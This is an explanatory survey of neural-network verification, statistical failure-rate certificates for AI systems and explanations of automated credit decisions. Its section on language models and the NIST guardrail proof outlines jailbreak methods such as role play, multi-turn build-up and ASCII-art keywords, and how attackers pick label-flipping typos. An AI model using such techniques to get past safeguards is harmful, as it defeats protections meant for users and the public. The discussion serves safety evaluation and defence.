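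A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers at first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when they ran the network themselves. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and comes with no claim of soundness, had 55 wrong answers or missing counterexamples under that rule, NeuralSAT had five and CORA two. The organisers then found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and not on another because of rounding. When they allowed a tolerance of one in a million, the counts rose to 437 for SobolBox, 20 for CORA, 19 for NNV, 17 for NeuralSAT and two for PyRAT. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

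These counts can miss errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If a tool wrongly declares a property true and no other tool finds a counterexample, the error goes unnoticed. For images in 100 categories, NNV declared 190 of the 200 properties true, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two disagreed on at least 19. This may be because NNV includes a method for larger networks that has only a probabilistic guarantee. To expose such errors, the organisers include some problems with known answers, among them a set in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find.

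### Rounding in the running network

Verifiers usually prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round numbers. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the format can't store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. Reordering the sum as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier that is sound for the real-number network can still give wrong bounds for the deployed one. They also showed that a deployed network can behave in ways that verifying the theoretical model doesn't reveal. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds.

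Reluplex had a related weakness because it used rounded arithmetic in its own calculations. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for certificates based on a network's sensitivity, the kind that LipNeXt uses. Such a certifier approves an input for changes of size ε if the winning class's lead in score over each other class, m, satisfies this condition, where L limits how fast m can change:

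m > Lε.

Murray tested an existing certifier that calculates in exact fractions and whose code other researchers had formally verified. For three image classifiers, a search found inputs with false certificates, but only for changes of between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search around ordinary test images found none at the usual sizes of 0.14 to 0.3. The search could have missed some, but rounding seems to be a small problem for normally trained networks like these. Rounding was a larger problem in a handwritten-digit classifier whose weights Murray had altered to increase the rounding error. The certifier approved 9,549 test images for that classifier, and at least 24 of those certificates were false.

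Murray's method adds an allowance for rounding to the right-hand side of the inequality. The allowance must cover every input within ε, because rounding could affect each one differently. The method still takes only milliseconds per image and certifies almost as many images as before on most models, though noticeably fewer on one set of colour photographs. It covers a fairly simple type of network and assumes that the hardware follows the standard rounding rules.

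### Checking the verifier and the model

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. Murray checked the theory behind the new method in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean. But the certifier that produced the results is separate Python code that nobody has verified.

Some verifiers produce a proof for a separate program to check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier itself. These proofs can be very long, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a way to remove unnecessary steps. This made proofs 37–82% shorter and reduced checking time by 30–88%, though verification took 7–20% longer. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope eventually to require such proofs from all competitors.

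A correct proof can also apply to a different network from the one in use, because verifiers normally analyse a converted copy of a model, and the conversion may change details such as how the network treats the edges of an image. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lets developers define a network inside Lean and use the same definition to run it and to prove things about it. Lean checks results from outside verifiers against this definition before accepting them. TorchLean marks the code that runs the network on graphics processors as outside the proof.

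Murray used AI tools to develop the Rocq proofs, then personally checked that the definitions, axioms and main theorems matched the intended mathematics, because proof assistants don't check this.

### What the properties leave to judgement

In aviation, such proofs are for the authority that has to approve the aircraft. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed the competition's problems on the remaining life of parts. The company describes tests of correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards showing that a trained model has no unintended functions. It cites its 2023 report with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on formal methods for "learning assurance". ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an international standard on formal methods for assessing neural networks. A joint technical report isn't an approval, though, and an authority given proofs of selected properties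 would still have to decide whether those were the right properties.

That decision mattered for the ACAS Xu results. Reluplex found counterexamples to two properties, and people interpreted them differently. They treated the inconsistent advice after "weak left" as a fault to correct by retraining. The other property, that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, was false for 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

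Katz and colleagues proved the head-on property for all 42 networks they tested. It covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more. If the two aircraft were at the same height, they would meet in less than a second, and a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees in that time. A turn in either direction also satisfies the property. The proof therefore does not show that the networks' advice prevents collisions. That would require proving that the advice comes early enough and that following it keeps the aircraft apart.

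## A proposed failure-rate certificate for AI systems

Verifiers like Reluplex need a network's weights and struggle with large models. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate that needs no access to the weights and could in principle apply to a network of any size. It would put an upper limit on how often a system fails, but would not cover every input. Levy and Perl argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require risk to be acceptable without giving a figure, so developers have no definite standard to show they have met.

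### A limit first, then a test

In the first stage, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of conditions in which the limit applies. For a camera, ε might include glare and sensor noise. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some drivers who obey it will still have accidents. Engineers can't calculate either limit from technical facts alone.

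In the second stage, a tester runs the system on inputs sampled from those conditions and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. The developer has to repeat the test after any material update. While the system is in use, a monitor should detect conditions outside ε and switch to a safe fallback.

Levy and Perl illustrate this with a car's emergency braking camera, and divide the limit among three conditions:

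ω₁ P(failure | glare) + ω₂ P(failure | scratched lens) + ω₃ P(failure | sensor noise) ≤ δ.

Each weight ω is the share of driving time in which the condition occurs. Suppose δ is one in a million, glare occurs 5% of the time, scratches 1% and noise always. The authority could then allow failure rates of 6 in a million for glare, 20 for scratches and 0.5 for noise. Multiplied by their weights, these rates contribute 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in a million, which add up to δ. Apart from the weight of 1 for noise, these numbers are invented. Levy and Perl give no figures for the other two weights, report no measured failure rate and leave a test on a real system to future work.

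### How RoMA and gRoMA work

The proposed test uses two existing tools. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced a method for estimating how often a random small change to one image makes a network confidently choose a wrong label:

1. Create about 1,000 randomly altered copies of the image, changing no value by more than a set amount.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest score that it gives to any wrong label.
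3. Check whether these scores fit a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test. If they don't, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable λ, and check again. If they still don't fit, stop without a result.
4. Work out how many standard deviations separate the average score from a threshold, such as 0.6, and read the probability of exceeding the threshold from the normal curve.

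In one example, the wrong-label scores have an average of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold is (0.6 − 0.499)/0.059 = 1.71 standard deviations above the average, so the estimated failure rate is 4.4%. (The paper prints 1.741 and a rate of 4.1%, which don't quite follow from its inputs.)

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended the method from one image to a whole category. It runs RoMA on a sample of images from the category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the likely error in that average. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that the sample average exceeds the true average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).

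gRoMA scores only the images that the network classifies correctly before any change. The network in the 2023 experiment misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images, and the score ignores such errors. A braking system that overlooked 6% of pedestrians in perfect conditions could therefore still get an excellent score. An authority would need a separate limit for those mistakes.

### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

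The normal distribution lets RoMA estimate very low failure rates from few samples, but only by extrapolating beyond them. A failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually little more than three above it.

Suppose a network is confidently wrong on one in 100,000 altered copies, and its scores on the rest follow a normal curve with the threshold six standard deviations from the mean. A sample of 1,000 will miss the bad copies 99% of the time. RoMA will then report a failure rate of one in a billion, when the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow region of failures could lead to a false certificate. The Anderson–Darling test is little help here, because it can only detect departures from normality that appear in the sample.

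Levy and Katz tried RoMA on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The raw scores passed the normality test for only 1,282 of 10,000 images. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result for about 90% of the 10,000. The average estimated failure rate ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats.

Levy and colleagues tested gRoMA on a different network, with 100 images per category, and obtained robustness scores between 99.52% and 99.91%. They calculated that the chance of an error above five percentage points was under 0.16% in every category. But that figure depends on the individual images' scores lying within five standard deviations of their average. If the scores are assumed only to lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 61%. Using about 920 images per category would reduce that bound to 1%, but it would still cover only errors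 from the choice of images, not errors in RoMA's extrapolation for each one.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, checked RoMA against an exact method, which keeps dividing the input space until each piece is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The two methods agreed to within one percentage point on six small artificial networks. But these networks failed on between 11% and 95% of inputs, so the comparison is little help in judging estimates of failure rates as low as one in a million. Levy and Perl's summary suggests that the comparison included the ACAS Xu networks, but the exact method timed out on all five that the researchers tried.

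### The cost of testing for rare failures

A tester can avoid the normality assumption by counting failures. By the rule of 3, about 3/δ independent tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below δ.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Time at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 3 seconds |
| One in a million | 3 million | 50 minutes |
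| One in a billion | 3 billion | 35 days |

These times are feasible for computer-generated noise, but not for real encounters with pedestrians. Noisy copies of one photograph also don't count as independent encounters.

To pass reliably, a system must have a true failure rate well below the limit of one in a million. At half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through three million tests without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

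Levy and Perl propose using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many tests are needed, and give the example of a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence. They don't give the number of tests for this example. With a margin of error of one in a billion, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73 million years at 1,000 tests per second. If every test passes, 4.6 billion tests are enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much larger number because it doesn't take into account that failures are rare.

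The figure of one in a billion comes from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Establishing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, so engineers combine evidence about the parts. Levy and Katz describe how manufacturers calculate the average time between failures of a jet engine and use it to analyse the safety of the whole system. For example, if three independent channels each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion.

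The aviation software standard DO-178 regulates how developers write, trace and check their code, so it isn't a precedent for certifying software by sampling. Levy and Perl want to test results instead of inspecting code, because inspecting a neural network's weights reveals little about its behaviour.

The units also differ. Levy and Perl use one in a billion for both quantities, but aviation's limit is per hour and RoMA's estimate is per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every misclassified image caused an accident, keeping to one accident in a billion hours would require a failure rate of about one in 10¹⁴ per image. A real braking system would probably use several images before acting, which would allow a looser limit, but calculating that limit would require modelling how errors in successive images are related.

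### Conformal prediction

Levy and Perl suggest using conformal prediction in future to avoid the normality assumption. The method makes a classifier return a set of labels that includes the correct one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. It needs n labelled examples that were not used in training.

Suppose a developer has nine such images and wants 80% coverage, so α = 0.2. The score of each image is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. From smallest to largest, the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85. The cutoff is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. Here k is 8, so the cutoff is 0.70.

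For a new image, the model returns the set of labels to which it gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. If it gives 0.50 to "pedestrian", 0.35 to "cyclist" and 0.15 to "road sign", the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}. A car designed to be cautious could brake whenever the set includes a label for a person.

The guarantee for a new input X with correct label Y and returned set C(X) is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

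The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the nine old images and the new one is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It is at or below the cutoff if it ranks first through eighth, which happens 80% of the time. The argument works for any model and any distribution of scores, but it fails if the developer calibrates in summer and the car drives in winter.

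The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new images. The coverage from any one calibration set varies around 80%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for sets of nine images and about 1.3 points for sets of 1,000.

Average coverage can also hide low coverage for one group. If 90% of images are taken by day and 10% at night, coverage of 95% by day and 45% at night gives 90% overall. Calibrating separately for each group fixes this if the developer knows which groups matter and has enough examples of each.

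Conformal prediction also needs many calibration examples to rule out rare failures. If n is less than 1/α − 1, k exceeds n and the model has to return every possible label. Missing the correct label at most once in a million therefore takes at least 999,999 calibration examples. A high coverage rate doesn't mean that the model's first choice is usually right, because a poor model can achieve it by returning long lists of labels.

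### Language models and random typing errors

Language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Levy and Perl cite research, co-written by Perl, in which minor formatting changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%.

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy and colleagues measured failure rates for two versions of BERT (a language model with 110 million parameters) that classify sentences as positive or negative. They first produced up to 1,000 variants of each of 1,821 test sentences by randomly replacing words with others of similar meaning. The better version kept the correct label for 97.2% of variants and the other for 96.6%. The scores were normally distributed for 82% of the sentences with the better version and 75% with the other.

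The researchers also replaced single letters to imitate typing errors. For these changes, RoMA's normality assumption failed even after the transformation. But there were few enough possible changes that the researchers could test them all, and they found exact failure rates of 5.4% and 6.2%. Estimates from 500 sentences were within 0.2 percentage points of these figures, so ordinary sampling worked well without the assumption.

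An attacker chooses changes deliberately. A sentence of 100 letters has 2,500 possible single-letter substitutions. If 5.4% of them change the label, the attacker has 135 to choose from, and random guessing alone would find one within 13 attempts about half the time. The attacker may also change more than one letter, which takes the sentence outside the tested distribution. Because attackers choose their inputs, a chatbot that fails on one ordinary prompt in a million could fail on every prompt that a skilled attacker writes.

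A chatbot is also harder to test than BERT, which returns one of two labels. Someone has to decide whether each of the chatbot's answers counts as a failure, and mistakes in those decisions would affect the bound.

### NIST's proof about AI safeguards

Levy and Perl's certificate explicitly excludes deliberate attacks. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) bases the proof on Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

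The theorem concerns a policy that blocks certain prompts and a checker C(T, p), which returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a valid proof of it. For any such checker, there is a truth T about the blocked prompts such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The main version assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. It also assumes infinitely many blocked prompts, because anyone can lengthen a harmful prompt by adding harmless text. The proof goes as follows:

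1. Let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so T is true for some blocked x.
2. Write a program that searches through blocked prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of T for some x. The program then outputs that x.
3. Only the number n in this program varies, and it takes about log₂ n bits to write. If n is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020 bits, far below n.
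4. If the checker ever accepted a proof, this short program would output x, which would make T false. A correct checker therefore never accepts one.

The truth that the checker can't confirm is about the length of computer programs. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. Vassilev states after the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't establish this. A system that answers 100 approved questions and refuses everything else meets the theorem's assumptions, yet no prompt evades its policy. That system would be a poor chatbot, and Vassilev's claim may well be true of useful ones, but it needs a different argument.

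Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The proof of this version has a further gap, because the theorem requires T to be true but unconfirmed, and T is false if short programs can output every blocked prompt.

The practical evidence is stronger. Vassilev describes attackers who hide a request in role play, build up to it over several messages or draw key words in ASCII art. He also cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

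NIST concludes that AI systems need ongoing security work. It recommends that organisations constantly search for new attacks, update the safeguards against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. Updates can help because the proof doesn't include a method for finding prompts that work.

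Combining this approach with Levy and Perl's certificate would require a lot of testing. If each weekly update to the safeguards counted as material, a failure-rate limit of one in a million would require about 156 million clean tests a year.

### Objections to a single acceptable number

*Science of Safe AI* objects that safety can involve several aims that conflict or cannot be measured on a common scale. A braking system can miss a pedestrian or brake hard for a shadow, and reducing one error may increase the other. Levy and Katz suggest separate limits for different categories, such as a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs. Levy and Perl's weights reflect only how often each condition occurs, so the authority would have to account for severity when setting these limits.

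Some harms may not suit a numerical limit. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues in *The Developing Law of AI* that harms to dignity, equality and other rights fit poorly into risk regulation, and that such regulation presumes society should use the technology. Levy and Perl leave fairness and explainability to other rules, so their certificate would do little for two of the people they mention at the outset, a loan applicant and someone whom an algorithm flags for criminal investigation.

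Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, object to fixed regulatory limits for AI because the technology is so changeable and varied. Levy and Perl address this by retesting systems after updates and monitoring the conditions of use. This works if developers can tell when conditions have changed, which is harder with a chatbot than with a camera that encounters fog.

The certificate also raises the question of who may decide how many failures are acceptable. Levy and Perl argue that developers already make this choice, silently, when they release a system, and that publishing δ would let the people affected see and contest it. They want governments to set the number after public deliberation, and standards bodies to turn it into technical rules. They accept that this will be hard where AI replaces human instinct, as in emergency medicine, because there is no accident record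 or public agreement to start from. They say no major jurisdiction has yet begun this process.

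## Explaining credit decisions with Shapley values

A low failure rate doesn't explain why a lender refused a particular customer. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that customer a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A common way to explain such a decision is to calculate Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs.

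### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by neither explaining the logic of the assessment nor justifying its silence. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the Administrative Court in Vienna held that CK should receive her data, the formula and the values assigned to her. It asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR required in practice.

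According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* traces this point to paragraph 59, on complex formulas. A detailed description of every step wouldn't be concise and intelligible either.

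The Court suggested telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The current rule is *§ 1002.9 Notifications* in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B. A lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal, and must give the specific principal reasons or tell her how to request them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

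The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to match the factors that the lender actually scored. They need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons, both of which look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants and the other the average for those who only just passed. The choice can change the main reason:

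| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average for all applicants | 35 | 40 |
| Average for those who just passed | 25 | 45 |

One applicant lost 15 points on income and 10 on credit history when compared with all applicants, but 5 on income and 15 on credit history when compared with those who just passed. The lender may give either factor as the main reason, depending on which group it uses for comparison.

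In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, though not necessarily for good, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists guidance on refusals by AI models among them. One such document, a CFPB circular (2023), had warned lenders not to pick reasons from a sample form if those reasons didn't fit. The bureau did not dispute the guidance's content in its withdrawal notice, as NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out, and the regulation still applies. The CFPB's summary of its April 2026 amendments, *12 CFR Part 1002*, says they removed disparate-impact liability but mentions no change to refusal notices. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that a new circular in May 2026 restates lenders' duty on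 refusal notices when they use machine-learning models, but the bureau doesn't appear to have posted it.

Complying is harder with complex models. JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month* reports that CFPB examiners found that some car lenders used models with more than a thousand inputs, and that some lenders had never checked whether their method of selecting reasons gave accurate results. In November 2026 the campaign group Better Markets complained that AI guidance from another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ignored loan refusals that come without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

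### Dividing a score among its causes

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee applied his method to models' predictions in a tool called SHAP, which treats the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings.

Let v(S) be the change in the model's output from a baseline when only the features in the set S are known. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a risk score 50 points above the baseline. Her income alone would add 10 points and her credit history alone would add 20. The remaining 20 points come only from the combination, so it isn't obvious how to divide them between the two features.

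Shapley required four properties, or axioms:

- Efficiency, also called completeness: the credits add up to the whole change, here 50.
- Symmetry: two features that always contribute equally get equal credit.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in those two.

He proved that exactly one formula satisfies all four. With n features, feature i receives

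φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average of what the feature adds over all the orders in which the features could arrive. If income comes first it adds 10, and if it comes second it adds 50 − 20 = 30, so it receives 20. History adds either 20 or 40 and receives 30.

The same example shows why no other division is possible. The score splits into three parts: 10 points that need only income, 20 that need only history, and 20 that need both. Income gets all of the first part and history all of the second, by efficiency and the null-player axiom. They share the third equally, by symmetry. Additivity then gives 10 + 10 = 20 for income and 20 + 10 = 30 for history. Any v can be split this way, with one part for each set of features (some parts may be negative), so the same argument proves the theorem.

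Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for every set of features. With 20 features there are about a million sets, and with a thousand there are far too many to list. Software therefore samples the sets or uses the structure of particular models, such as decision trees.

### What it means to remove a feature

The theorem takes v as given, but a credit model normally needs a value for every input. To calculate v for income alone, someone has to decide what to put in place of the credit history.

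Suppose a model gives a risk score of 100 to people with low incomes and 0 to everyone else, and ignores their postcodes. Half of all applicants have low incomes, but in one postcode 80% do. An applicant from there with a low income scores 100. Her Shapley values depend on how the lender fills in the missing features:

| Source of the missing values | Credit to income | Credit to postcode |
|---|---|---|
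| One fixed applicant with a high income | 100 | 0 |
| Applicants drawn at random | 50 | 0 |
| Applicants who share the known features | 35 | 15 |

In the last row, her postcode alone raises the expected score from 50 to 80, because it is evidence of a low income. All three rows satisfy the axioms. A US lender that used the last method could cite a factor that its model never scored, which the commentary forbids. Random replacement avoids this, but it can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's output for them may be meaningless.

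For a scorecard that adds up points, random replacement gives the same shortfalls as the Regulation B example, so the two methods in the commentary are Shapley values with different comparison groups.

Statisticians have found no fully satisfactory way to handle correlated features. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2024), in *Feature Importance*, argue that Shapley values do not remove the effect of correlation, contrary to some claims, and question whether their axioms suit the problem. They call correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain" because it introduces other biases.

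When features are correlated, the explanation can also depend on chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings with different random seeds, SHAP may rank each of them first about half the time. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete. If two equally good models rank the features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same for both must either misdescribe one of them or declare a tie, which makes it incomplete.

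They propose averaging the values over at least 25 models. That suits research into which features matter across all applicants, which is also what the theorem concerns. But if the lender used a single model to refuse the applicant, an average over 25 doesn't describe that decision. A reason that is accurate for the model in use stays accurate even if another random seed would have produced a different reason, though she might reasonably object that chance decided it.

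### Questions that attributions can't answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more damaging result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear (linearity is essentially the additivity axiom), including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

Consider two models that use income as their only feature. Both give an applicant who earns £30,000 a risk score of 50, and both have an average score of 20 over all applicants. Completeness therefore requires the method to attribute 50 − 20 = 30 points to income in both models. Earning another £1,000 would lower her score to 40 in the first model but raise it to 60 in the second, although people on much higher incomes still get low scores there. The attributions are identical, so nobody can tell from them whether earning more would help. Linearity extends the argument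 to models with many features.

For any rule that turns attributions into a yes-or-no answer to such a question, the theorem states that

lowest P(rule gives yes, when yes is correct) ≤ highest P(rule gives yes, when no is correct),

where the lowest and highest are taken over the possible models. In the worst case, the rule is no better than a coin toss. The theorem covers questions about what happens near the applicant's own data, such as whether a small change would help her or whether the model relies on an irrelevant feature. It has two main conditions. The baseline must include people unlike the applicant, and the possible models must be varied enough that their behaviour near her doesn't determine their behaviour elsewhere.

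Neural networks easily meet the second condition, but linear models don't. In a linear model, income's credit is its weight times the applicant's distance from the average, so anyone who knows that distance can recover the weight. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) makes this complaint about the field in general: the guarantees hold in simple cases, where people least need an explanation. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since Shapley values have both.)

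SHAP's developers don't appear to have published a direct reply. The best defence is probably that the theorem concerns a question SHAP wasn't designed to answer. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. Those values describe how an applicant's score came to differ from a baseline, which is close to what Regulation B asks for. This is a fair defence of using SHAP in a US refusal notice, but not of using it to advise applicants on what to change. For that, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that querying the model directly can work better, as in the example, where one query with an income of £31,000 is enough.

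### Proving that some facts were enough

Logic-based explanations drop the idea of dividing credit. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, use the standard definition. For a classifier κ and an applicant x, a set of features S is sufficient if

κ(y) = κ(x) for every possible applicant y who has the same values as x on S.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped. Suppose a lender scores applicants as follows and approves those with at least 50 points:

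| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| No past default | 100 | 60 |
| Past default | 0 | 0 |

A self-employed applicant with a past default scores 0. The default alone is enough for refusal, and self-employment isn't. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 40, and the Shapley values are −35 for the default and −5 for self-employment. Self-employment therefore receives a negative value even though it makes no difference to the score of anyone with a default. When one factor leads to automatic refusal, as it does here, Regulation B requires the lender to disclose that factor.

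Critics have found cases in which SHAP ranks features in the wrong order. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) lists several proposed replacements, including indices that political scientists use to measure how often a voter is decisive. Marques-Silva's *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a corrected version of SHAP called nuSHAP. In this example, an index that credited features only for making a set sufficient would give all the credit to the default.

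A program can find an abductive explanation by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one at a time. At each step, a verifier like those for ACAS Xu has to prove that the remaining features still force the decision. If each proof took the 116 seconds that the verification competition allowed for an ACAS Xu problem, an explanation could take 39 minutes for a model with 20 features and 32 hours for one with a thousand. Explaining a decision tree is much quicker, but explaining a large network may be infeasible. The explanation may also contain too many features to be useful. In its commentary, the CFPB says that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

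The result also depends on which applicants count as possible. Cooper and Bousdira describe a free training course for people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. An explanation method that treats these conditions as unrelated must cite both to explain why someone is eligible. But only employed people can be on maternity leave, so "not employed" is enough. They prove that checking that protected features alone never change a classifier's decision is coNP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but proving that none exists may take very long. Their upper bounds on the difficulty of finding explanations without protected features are higher still.

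### Naming a change that would have helped

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the decision, as the Court of Justice suggested. The usual method looks for the approved applicant x′ closest to the real one:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to κ(x′) = approve.

Suppose a lender awards two points for each £1,000 of income and five for each year of credit history, and approves applicants with at least 100 points. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and four years of history scores 80. She could reach 100 by earning £10,000 more, by waiting four years, or by earning £5,000 more and waiting two. Which change is smallest depends on how d weighs a year against £1,000, and the mathematics doesn't determine that. The program also needs information about what people can change. Nobody can acquire four years of history by next month, and moving to a better-paid job might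 reset an applicant's length of employment.

Checking a counterfactual takes one run of the model. Finding one can also take few runs. If a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, five runs are enough to locate the required income to the nearest £1,000 within a range of £32,000. Proving that no smaller change would work is much harder for a complex model. It is the same problem as proving that a photograph has no adversarial example within a given distance.

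A correct counterfactual describes the model on the day of the decision. If the lender retrains the model or raises the cutoff while the applicant is finding a better job, it may refuse her again.

### Contesting a wrong record

Suppose the default on the self-employed applicant's file belongs to somebody else. Whether correcting it will get her the loan depends on the cutoff:

| | Cutoff of 50 | Cutoff of 70 |
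|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the score | Default −35, self-employment −5 | Default −35, self-employment −5 |
| Sufficient for refusal | Default | Default alone, or self-employment alone |
| Change needed for approval | No default | No default, and a salaried job |

The Shapley values correctly point her to the default, but they are the same at both cutoffs, so she can't tell from them whether the error mattered. The lender could calculate them for the yes-or-no decision instead. At a cutoff of 70, each feature would then get −12.5 percentage points, but she still couldn't tell from this that both have to change.

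The counterfactual explanation best supports the claim that an applicant can contest a decision, especially if the lender reruns the model with her corrected record. The logic-based explanation also helps if she wants to challenge the rule itself, because it proves that the lender would refuse any self-employed applicant at a cutoff of 70. A list of Shapley values supports only the narrower claim that the lender has given its main reasons.

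She also needs to see the record and be able to correct it. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes. Even then, she has to trust that the lender explained the same model it used to refuse her, because only a separate proof could establish this.

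## Zero-knowledge proofs about a model and its decisions

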